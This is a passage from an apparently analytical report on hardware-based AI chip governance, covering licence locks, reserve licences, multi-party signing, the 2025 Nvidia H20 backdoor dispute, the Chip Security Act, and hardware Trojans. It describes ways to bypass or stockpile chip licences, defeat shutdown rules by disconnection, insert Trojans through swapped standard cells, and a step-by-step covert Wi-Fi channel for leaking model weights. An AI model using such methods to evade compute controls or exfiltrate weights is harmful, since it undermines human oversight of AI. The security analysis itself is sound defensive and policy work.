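4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last just under six days at 2 billion cycles a second. The owner of an offline chip could request licences by email and carry them to the chip by hand. Petrie estimated that a firmware update could add the scheme to existing chips within a year, and Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features. A state could therefore need licences for chips it had bought without any such condition.

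The later design is much harder to bypass. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling something essential, such as part of the circuitry that adds numbers or routes data. Each block generates a random number and works only after it receives a licence signed for that number. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control, and so would an inspected state trying to free its own chips in an emergency.

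Compulsory firmware updates can work like licences that must be renewed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the guarantee processor could block a chip that has not installed an update for, say, three months. CNAS proposed a security module with a similar rule, so that owners would have to install security fixes. Under either rule, whoever signs the updates could disable the chips by withholding the next one.

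A poisoned update is harder to anticipate, because the host installs it willingly. The host could try each update on a few chips first, but harmful code set to run on a later date would pass the trial. A three-month expiry also limits how long the trial can last.

A geofence disables a chip that leaves a permitted area. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also suggests that a chip could deactivate itself after sustained unexpected movement. A state that moved its chips by lorry to protect them from bombing might disable them in doing so. Damaged cables could also make chips fail their location checks and shut down, even if nobody had decided to disable them.

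Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider location locks less open to abuse than individual licences, because the owner of the landmark servers can target chips by location but can't target individual devices. This protects a company that a government might want to single out, but does little for a state whose enemy wants to disable every chip in the country.

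### Why the first days of a war matter most

A hostile government can probably use remote disablement only once, because the victim would then start bypassing the locks and looking for another supplier, and other customers would reconsider their purchases. The best time to use it is therefore when losing computing for a few weeks, until the victim adapts, would do the most damage.

At the start of a war, armed forces need to process satellite images and intercepted messages, plan how to move supplies, and defend their networks. If they depend on AI for this work, a shutdown would disrupt it when demand was highest. A shutdown could also disrupt civilian services, as the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates did, but refusing to renew licences could affect every data centre in a country at once.

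A shutdown is reversible, unlike a missile strike. The controlling government could offer to restore the chips in return for a concession, or delay a few licence renewals during a dispute and blame a technical fault. An embargo on new chips limits only a state's future computing capacity, whereas licences let the issuer disable chips that the state already owns and relies on.

In peacetime, the inspector has reasons not to disable the other side's chips, including keeping its access to that side's data centres and protecting its own companies' chip sales. Those reasons would matter much less if the two states were at war.

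### Thirty-day licences and a 180-day reserve

Suppose the state with ten thousand chips needs a new licence for each chip every 30 days, and the expiry dates are spread evenly over the month. If the authority stops renewing licences, about 333 chips become idle each day, so half the fleet is idle by day 15 and all of it by day 30.

Now suppose that each chip also has a 180-day reserve of signed licences. The state draws on the reserve as the current licences expire, and no chip stops before day 180.

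| Days after the refusal | Idle chips without a reserve | Idle chips with a 180-day reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 180 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 195 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 210 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The even spread of expiry dates matters because, if all the licences expired on the first of the month, the authority could stop the whole fleet overnight by refusing to renew them the day before.

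Even a gradual loss of chips would quickly disrupt a large training run, because the chips work in step and the operator would have to keep restarting from a saved copy on fewer machines. Services for users could shrink more smoothly. If essential services needed a fifth of the fleet, the state could keep them going until day 24 without any reserve.

Six months would give the state time to negotiate, ask other countries for help and move essential work to unlocked computers. It would not be long enough to replace the fleet with a new kind of chip, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take years.

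The inspector objects that a cheating state could use the same six months for a prohibited training run. This risk grows with the size of the state's fleet. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the state uses 40% of that capacity. Between the refusal and day 210, ten thousand chips could perform about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below a limit of 10^26. A fleet of 100,000 chips could perform ten times as many, so its reserve would have to be only about two weeks to keep it below the limit. A long reserve is therefore easiest to grant to states with few chips, so the states with the most computing to lose would get the least protection.

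The published licence designs make it difficult to build up a reserve of licences. Petrie's 2024 proposal lists stockpiling as an attack, because it would let owners keep running their chips through a halt in licensing. As a countermeasure, before issuing more licences, regulators could require a signed statement from each chip that it had used its earlier ones. In the 2025 design, a licence is valid only for the random number that a block has just generated, so nobody can sign one in advance. Petrie also sketches a block that uses its own identifier and a running count instead of a random number. Because the next number is predictable, that version could in principle accept licences signed in advance.

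Power cuts are another weakness, because in the 2024 design a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its current licence. An enemy that refused renewals and attacked the electricity grid could therefore use up the reserve early. If the reserve were six 30-day licences, seven power cuts would exhaust it and the licence already in use. With one-day licences, each power cut would waste less, but the chip has to record every licence permanently, and Petrie thought existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits for this.

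In the 2025 design, the allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so one power cut during a refusal would stop every affected chip. Backup power would give some protection. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

### Voting to renew and voting to shut down

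Ansari found that proposals for several governments to share the power to disable chips had not been developed into detailed designs. Whether the governments vote to keep the chips running or to stop them makes a large difference to the inspected state.

Suppose five parties each hold a signing key. If three must approve every renewal, any three can stop the chips by refusing. If three must instead approve a shutdown, the chips run by default until three parties vote to stop them.

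Both rules require three hostile parties to stop the chips, but under the renewal rule, a party that cannot respond has the same effect as a hostile one. If a cyberattack disables two parties' signing computers and a third party is hostile, only two signatures are available and the chips stop. Under the shutdown rule, the chips would continue because there is only one vote to stop them.

The shutdown rule suits a state that fears sabotage, war damage or bureaucratic delay. Like a direct command, it works only if the message reaches the chips, so a cheating state could defeat it by unplugging the network cable or keeping its chips at a secret site. The renewal rule suits an inspector that fears hidden chips, because those chips stop without renewal even if nobody can find them.

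If a renewal needs signatures from k of n parties, stopping the chips takes n − k + 1 refusals. The table applies this to five parties, one of which is the inspected state.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | Other parties whose support the inspected state needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |

Alliances matter more than the number of parties. Suppose five parties can sign a licence renewal: the inspected state, its one ally, the inspector and two of the inspector's allies. If renewal needs three signatures, the inspector and its allies can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs two, the inspected state and its ally can keep the chips running. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips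 stopped. If the inspected state were one of them, it could license its own chips, which would protect it completely from remote disablement but leave the inspector unable to enforce anything.

A state is safer if new restrictions on chips need every approver's consent, because it can then veto a rule aimed at its own chips. But if each set of rules expires, one state could also lock every chip by refusing to sign any update. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require all the approvers to sign a change to the rules, but only some of them to extend the existing ones.

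They found problems with this too. If one signature could extend the old rules, a state might publicly agree to a stricter update and secretly keep the old version running in some of its data centres. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, two blocs could coerce the third by refusing to sign.

Voting also increases the number of keys an intruder would need to destroy or steal. Petrie warns that someone who destroyed every copy of a licensing key would disable the chips permanently, and that someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. With five keys and a threshold of three, the intruder would have to destroy three or steal three. Backup copies make the keys harder to destroy but easier to steal.

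None of this helps if the manufacturer can bypass the vote. In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. A new firmware version could replace the five parties with one, or contain a separate shutdown command. Petrie and Aarne therefore require that the guarantee processor accept an update only if enough of the named parties have authorised it.

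### The case for an enforcement lock

Reports from a chip can reveal a violation but can't end it. CNAS argued that operating licences would give governments a remedy when someone had obtained chips illegally or refused a required check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares licensing to a pause button that governments or international bodies could use after the chips were in service. Licences also address hidden data centres, because a state that moves chips to a secret site loses the use of them when the licences expire, even if inspectors never find the site.

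The other ways to respond to a violation can be slow or dangerous. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, withdrawal of security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and cyber or military attacks. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut off electricity fast enough, even to stop an escaped AI system on American soil.

A lock also makes it harder to leave an agreement suddenly. Without a lock, every party keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips that it could switch to prohibited work within hours. Aarne and Petrie warn that the collapse of an agreement based only on verification could set off a very rapid race.

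Remote locks have already stopped stolen machines in wartime. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and sent some of it to Chechnya. CNN quoted a Ukrainian businessman who said the thieves could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The lock served the rightful owner in this case, but a farmer who had bought the same harvester would also depend on a distant party not to disable it, even in the middle of a war.

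In December 2023, researchers from the Polish security group Dragon Sector said they had found code in trains made by Newag that stopped the trains from running after they had spent time at competitors' repair workshops. The code used the workshops' coordinates as a geofence. Newag denied having put locks in its software. The train operators were Newag's own customers and had no treaty dispute with anyone. They had only sent their trains elsewhere for maintenance.

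AI chip makers have some experience with restrictions of this kind. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit, because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

The main objection to enforcement is that the wrong people can gain control of the mechanism that disables chips. A new government may inherit the signing keys from one that promised restraint, a court may order the manufacturer to cooperate, or an intruder may steal the keys. Rules about proper use do not remove the capability. On the US debate over AI kill switches, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*,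 a draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip's functions "without due process". That might reassure an American company, but a foreign state could hardly expect an American court to protect it during a war with the United States.

A lock may also make cheating more attractive. Aarne and Petrie compare the value of staying in an agreement, which they set at 1, with the expected value of breaking it first. Staying is the better choice if:

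W × (1 − D) × P < 1

W is the value of winning an unrestricted AI race, D is the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and P is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, an agreement is stable if P is below 74%.

If the agreement relies only on reports, the other side can respond as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps P fairly close to 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way to unlock its own chips could race ahead while its rival's were still locked, and could refuse to sign the rival's next update. If this raised P from 60% to 80%, the expected value of cheating would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable. The values of W and D are rough guesses, and the model leaves out much of what governments care about, but it does show a drawback of enforcement that would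 affect the inspector as well as the inspected state.

### Designs that remove or limit the weapon

The most direct protection is to leave out the disable function. The chips would report on their use, and governments would respond to violations by other means. Aarne and Petrie say that this kind of agreement would give governments no new power to restrict anyone's computing. The inspected state would still have to ensure that a firmware update could not add such a power later. It could insist that the chips accept only updates signed by both it and the manufacturer, and that no firmware version expire. The inspector would then have no way to force the state to repair a security flaw, though it could use attestation to check which version the chips were running.

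An inspector worried about secret data centres may find this insufficient. Baker and colleagues describe an alternative in which the chips still need licences, but the inspected state issues them. A few of the state's own chips could approve licence requests. The inspector could not refuse a licence, but it would know which chips approve them and would see every licence by monitoring all communication with those chips, either through a network tap or by controlling physical access.

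In the example of ten thousand declared chips with 30-day licences, the inspector would expect to count about ten thousand licences a month. If it counted twelve thousand, it would have reason to ask about the extra two thousand. If the state withheld licences from its secret chips to keep the count down, those chips would stop working. The inspector could therefore detect hidden chips without being able to disable any.

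This protection depends on who controls the licensing chips in practice. A saboteur could destroy them, leaving the state unable to license the rest of its fleet. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure storage that lets the inspector confirm nobody is using them. The state should also require a tap that only copies the traffic. If every licence had to pass through the inspector's device, the inspector could block renewals by making the device fail.

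Secure storage could also make a reserve of licences more acceptable to the inspector. The state could keep 180 days of signed licences in a sealed vault on its own territory, and the inspector could visit regularly to check the seals. In an emergency the state could open the vault without permission, and the inspector would know from the broken seals. A cheating state could also open the vault, so the size of the reserve would still have to depend on the size of the fleet. The chips would also have to accept licences signed months earlier, which the random-number design doesn't allow.

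Throttling is milder than stopping the chips, but how much milder depends on the remaining speed. In the RAND scheme that drops an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance, 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. At 25%, they would do the work of 2,500, which might be enough for essential services. A large training run would take four times as long but could still finish.

A limit on how many chips can work together would separate these uses better. Aarne and Petrie describe a "baseline ruleset" that would take effect when a chip's current rules expired. It could allow any computation in small clusters with slow outside connections, and permanently permit work the parties had previously approved, such as running a model they had found safe. Hospitals and government offices could keep using their existing AI systems, while new large-scale training would stop. The state would still lose work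 that needed a large cluster. Aarne and Petrie consider such a ruleset very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

Baker and colleagues point out that disconnecting the monitoring equipment from outside networks would make it hard for an inspector to send one message to many devices at once. Tamper detectors that can destroy the chip need similar isolation. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* separates the detector and its response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

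An air gap does not stop a licence from expiring, and it slows renewal because someone has to carry each licence in. It also can't prevent harm from code already on the chip when the state disconnected it. If the state trusts the chip itself, the strongest combination is an air gap, firmware that changes only with the state's consent, and licences from the state's own chips. The inspector would still learn how many chips were running, but would have to rely on other governments to respond to a violation.

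## The dispute over tracking and shutdown features in Nvidia's chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia explain whether one of its AI chips, the H20, contained hidden features for tracking the chip or shutting it down. The regulator was reacting largely to a debate in Washington about such features, which no law yet required. It had no treaty to enforce and did not report finding a suspicious chip.

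### From a bill in Washington to a summons in Beijing

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track AI chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster was planning a bill that would require regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

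The Chip Security Act, which Foster and other members of Congress introduced that May, covered tracking but left out the start-up lock. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". A reader in Beijing could easily take "existing" to mean that the chips already had such features.

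China's Ministry of State Security had also warned on 21 July that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use them to switch on cameras or collect data, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

Ten days later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay within US export limits. The US government had blocked its sale in April and had only just agreed to allow it again.

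A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs estimates that a company would probably be fined no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The regulator had opened one into the US memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

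### The evidence

The regulator said it was suspicious because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It did not publish a circuit diagram, firmware or a record of an unexplained transmission.

The claim about tracking resembles what Foster and the experts had told Reuters. The claim about shutdown is harder to support, because Foster's start-up lock and Petrie's firmware licences were proposals for features Nvidia could build, and a proposal is weaker evidence than a shutdown feature found in a chip.

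Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. A spokesperson said the chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Export Compliance Daily, *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips*, 2025). The security expert Bruce Schneier reported the accusation in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) without endorsing or rejecting it. No independent examination of the H20 that would settle the matter has become public.

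The public case for a deliberate backdoor is therefore weak, but Nvidia could not easily disprove it because it keeps its designs secret. Even if its denial was entirely accurate, a Chinese buyer would still have to worry that the next firmware update could add a backdoor. Handing the designs to the regulator might have answered some of these doubts, but it would have revealed trade secrets to a government that wants Chinese companies to replace Nvidia.

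The Chinese government also had commercial reasons to discourage sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after two US cabinet members publicly called it far from Nvidia's best and said selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. China's Ministry of Commerce denied asking for the sales to resume. Officials may have been sincerely worried about sabotage and also glad of a reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. The public record doesn't show which mattered more.

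### State media and the Clipper chip

The day after the summons, the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* published a commentary calling on Nvidia to provide "convincing security proofs". On 10 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow the H20 to be shut down remotely, and reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy it.

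Between these two attacks, on 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply aimed at Washington as much as Beijing, since some American commentators and policymakers wanted kill switches in exported chips. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The company argued that hackers could exploit such features and that no secret backdoor could be a good one.

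Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting the authorities listen in with legal permission. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the field identifying the key to investigators relied on only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try up to 65,536 values until a fake field passed the check, then make encrypted calls that the authorities could not read. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

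The comparison with the Clipper chip is strongest for a kill switch. In both cases a government would hold a power over equipment that other people own, and anyone who stole the keys would gain that power too. Foreign buyers also had a reason to avoid a telephone that the US government could tap. The comparison is weaker for location checks, because a signed reply to a ping does not decrypt anything. The flaw Blaze found also hurt the authorities, who lost their access, more than it hurt the phone's owner. In an inspection, that flaw would count as an authentication failure, whereas China's complaint about the H20 concerned certification.

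Reber also rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" and remote-wipe functions on smartphones, arguing that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. This distinction is reasonable as long as the software remains optional.

### What Chinese buyers and regulators did next

Chinese officials then went beyond asking questions. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The press also reported that month that US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. These trackers were separate devices and not part of the chips, but the reports are unlikely to have eased concerns.

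In September the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. By November, according to press reports, Beijing was requiring new data centres with state funding to use Chinese AI chips. These measures covered much more than the H20, which suggests that a finding in Nvidia's favour on that chip would not have restored its market in China.

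In January 2026 the United States opened sales of the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, Newsday reported. By December, according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Chinese policy and American restrictions both reduced the trade, so the lost sales do not show how much buyers feared a backdoor.

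Beijing also kept objecting to the American legislation. When senators moved in July 2026 to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, it denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. A draft from the bill's Republican sponsor, Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, lists the acceptable kinds:

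- **Audits**, in which inspectors periodically visit the approved site or take an inventory there.
- **Company attestations**, in which a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary certifies that it can account for all the chips. Commerce must first be satisfied that the company keeps continuous, secure control of them.
- **Pings** from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
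- **Other methods** that Commerce decides can verify location with significant confidence.

The attestation option suits an American cloud company with data centres abroad. A foreign company or government that runs its own chips could not use it and would have to accept inspectors, pings or another method the Commerce Department approved. The owners with the most reason to distrust the United States would therefore face the more intrusive options.

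Congress has changed the purpose of the check as well as its timing. Huizenga's draft of August 2025 called for "location verification". The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 calls for reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". A yes-or-no answer about whether a chip is in a given region could satisfy that wording while revealing much less than an address. But both versions also let the Commerce Department keep a central register of each exported chip's location and end user.

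The committee's text sets longer deadlines than the original bill, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The last column of the table assumes that the committee's version becomes law in December 2026.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
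| Rules for reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms on exported chips | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them within 2 years of the study | December 2030 |

Later drafting loosened the requirements further. Under a June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), the reporting rules "may include" a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The amendment also calls for flexibility in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad, a concession to foreign owners that the earlier drafts lacked.

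Huizenga's draft includes a rule of construction, a clause limiting how the law can be interpreted. Under this clause, the Act should not be read to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that weaken its cybersecurity. The Act should also not be read to require location hardware.

Under this clause, the Act would not oblige Commerce to demand a kill switch, but Nvidia could still add one and a later Congress could still require one. The draft that CSIS described was stronger on this point because it included a due-process prohibition. Huizenga's draft also lets Commerce look for improvements that serve any national-security or foreign-policy objective it considers appropriate. A Chinese official could read that as permission to turn a tracking system into something else, even if an American lawyer might consider the wording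 routine.

### The American argument over the bill

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued that the United States needed confidence that its chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). Huizenga's draft adds the commercial argument that better tracking could justify looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Buyers there might accept a location check in exchange for more chips.

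The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Cybersecurity critics, such as the R Street Institute, worry more about what hackers could do with a system that works. Huizenga's draft partly addresses this concern by requiring Commerce to study new vulnerabilities and prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. That requirement applies to the stronger mechanisms that might follow years later.

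Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal background, criticises the bill as too weak. Rehman wants random or short-notice inspections, because an owner who knows when a periodic audit is due can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman would also make the register of locations and end users compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

In November 2026 Foster contradicted the industry's claim that chip tracking was infeasible. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview from *MIT Technology Review*, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster is a cosponsor with an interest in making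 the bill look practical. Still, the account is plausible for simple location checks, because Nvidia had already released software that could estimate a chip's country. It is little evidence of whether the checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

Foster also planned to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Eighteen months after the Chip Security Act left out a start-up lock, one of its sponsors was again planning to require one. Foster's plan does not show that the H20 contained a lock, but it makes Beijing's underlying worry that tracking would lead to control look more reasonable than it did in 2025.

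### The position in early December 2026

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence. For these customers, it was no longer the optional, user-controlled software that Reber had defended in 2025, though Nvidia had not added a kill switch. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg's reporters saw the wider compliance programme, which includes a new intelligence and national-security team, as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

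On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had approved adding the Chip Security Act and the two other bills to the defence bill. Faisal reports that this was the last approval needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Act was therefore likely to become law, but as of 4 December Congress had yet to vote on the final package.

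One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both this bill and the tracking bill become law, the newest chips that the United States tracks will legally be in other countries, such as those in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's records would include those countries' governments and companies because the United States suspects that some of them or their neighbours might resell chips to China.

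### How a treaty would differ

Beijing treated an export-control feature as a tool of espionage and sabotage before any law required it and without showing that the H20 contained it. The suspicion was understandable, because the US government wanted to deny China the best chips as well as track where chips went, and Mast described the bill as "about winning the AI Arms Race". Even a technically harmless location check would have met the same suspicion.

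A treaty would give the inspected state a say in what the feature does. That state could insist that the design be published, test sample chips, limit who receives the data, and require the same checks on the other side's chips. Under the Chip Security Act, Congress and the Commerce Department decide all of this, and they can change it without consulting the countries where the chips are. A treaty could also settle in advance what counts as proof that a chip has no backdoor. Nvidia and the Chinese regulator had no such standard, so the regulator could keep asking for more proof and Nvidia could only repeat its denial.

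Even with consent, the parties might have to begin with millions of chips that one of them designed and a tracking system that it first built to enforce an embargo. Reusing the export register for a treaty, as Rehman suggests, would save years of work, but it would require the inspected state to trust a database that its rival had compiled to keep chips away from it. A separate register under joint control would take longer to build but would be easier to accept.

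## Hidden circuits in chips and monitoring devices

Nvidia could not easily disprove the accusation about the H20, partly because nobody has a reliable way to show that a finished chip contains no hidden circuit. Such a circuit, called a hardware Trojan, is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture that leaves the normal functions working, so the owner has no reason to suspect it. Any sensor or network tap that an inspector brings into a data centre could also contain one.

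*VeriChat* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for hardware security checks, gives a simple example of a Trojan in a bought-in encryption circuit. The Trojan leaks the secret key through a status light after three particular bytes arrive in the right order. Three random bytes would match about once in 17 million attempts, so an automated test might trigger it by chance. With a 16-byte trigger, the odds would be one in 3.4 × 10^38, so random testing would be useless.

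### Where a Trojan can enter

According to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, the risk arises mostly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Most chip companies buy some blocks of their designs from other firms and arrange them with specialised software, and a Trojan could enter through either the blocks or the software.

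The finished layout then goes to a foundry, the factory that makes the chip. An attacker who wants to add circuitry there has to find empty space in the layout or create some by moving other parts. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes moving parts as extremely hard, because it can disrupt the chip's timing and delay the order, either of which might expose the attack.

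*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) describes an attack that needs no extra space on the chip. Designers build chips largely from standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each do one simple logical job. An attacker could replace a cell in the layout file with a different one of the same size. A single foundry employee with access to the file could do this, as could someone who intercepted it on its way to the foundry, and the foundry would then make the altered chip as usual.

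At later stages, a company that packages chips could substitute a different piece of silicon, and someone could swap a whole device during delivery, a repair or an inspector's visit. An inspected state therefore has to keep watch over a device after examining it.

### Leaking secrets and failing on command

A Trojan that leaks data needs access to a secret and a way to send it out, while one that sabotages the chip needs only a trigger, such as a pattern in the data the chip processes or a counter reaching a preset value. Cutting a data centre's outside connections is therefore a much better defence against leaks than against sabotage. A state's chips could contain a hidden kill switch even if the agreement it negotiated doesn't provide for one.

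Reviewing the software would reveal neither kind, because source code only describes what the chip should do. Dorschel and colleagues showed this with Ibex, an open-source processor. They replaced three cells in one version of its layout and two in another, so the circuit that checks a program's privileges always gave permission. Any program could then read protected memory, even though the code was unchanged. They worked with complete layouts but did not manufacture the chips. An owner might notice this Trojan when a forbidden operation succeeded. A version with a secret trigger would require changing many more cells.

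Attestation doesn't help either, because it measures firmware and settings, not circuits. Nor can a firmware update remove a Trojan from the silicon.

### Sending a model's weights out by radio

In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (October 2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues demonstrated a Trojan that hides a model's weights in ordinary Wi-Fi transmissions. They used two programmable radios, called bladeRF boards, one as the victim's device and the other as the thief's receiver. Each board has a chip with reconfigurable circuits, so the researchers could add the Trojan without making a new chip.

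The board had too little room for an AI accelerator, so the experiment used weights supplied from outside instead. It is therefore good evidence for the radio link, but it did not test the connection between a Trojan and a working accelerator's memory.

Every Wi-Fi frame (a short burst of data) starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver detect it and synchronise. An ordinary receiver then discards the pattern. It consists of 12 tones at different frequencies, and the Trojan used eight of them to send one byte per frame:

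1. The Trojan reads the next byte of the weights from memory.
2. For each bit that is a one, it weakens the corresponding tone by 15%. For a zero, it leaves the tone alone.
3. The thief's receiver averages the four unaltered tones and compares the other eight with that average to recover the byte.

The ordinary receiver made no more errors than before when the researchers weakened the tones by 15%, but it made more at 20%. The Trojan increased the share of the board's logic in use from 31% to 32%.

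A full-length frame, including its pauses and acknowledgement, takes about 322 microseconds. Barbaza and colleagues calculated that sending one byte per frame gives a rate of 3,105 bytes per second, or about 25 kbit/s. The thief would have to be within Wi-Fi range, which they put at roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors and 100 metres or more outdoors.

Noise corrupts some of the stolen bits. When the signal was 1,000 times stronger than the noise (30 decibels), fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, and every model tested worked as well as the original after a single transmission. When the signal was 100 times stronger (20 decibels), about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, and only a small digit-recognition model with 8-bit weights kept its accuracy. The 32-bit version of that model began to fail when one bit in 10,000 was wrong. The largest model, a 22 MB image classifier called MobileNetV3-Large,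 began to fail when less than one bit in 10 million was wrong.

The Trojan sends the weights in a loop, so the thief can correct these errors by collecting several copies and taking the majority value of each bit. With the weaker signal, three copies reduced the error rate to below one in 100,000, and nine reduced it to below one in 100 million. One copy of MobileNetV3-Large takes just under two hours to send, so nine would take about 18 hours.

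A leading model would take far longer. The table applies the same rate to some of the secrets discussed earlier.

| Secret | One copy | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model | 10 years | 92 years |
| 100 MB private adapter | 9 hours | 3.4 days |
| 10 kB description of an algorithm | 3 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 256-bit signing key | 0.01 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

The experiment is weak evidence that a thief could steal a leading model this way, but the thief would have the smaller secrets within days at most. The attack also needs a device that already transmits by radio, which data-centre accelerators ordinarily don't. An inspected state should therefore refuse any monitoring device that contains a wireless transmitter.

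### What shielding and isolation can do

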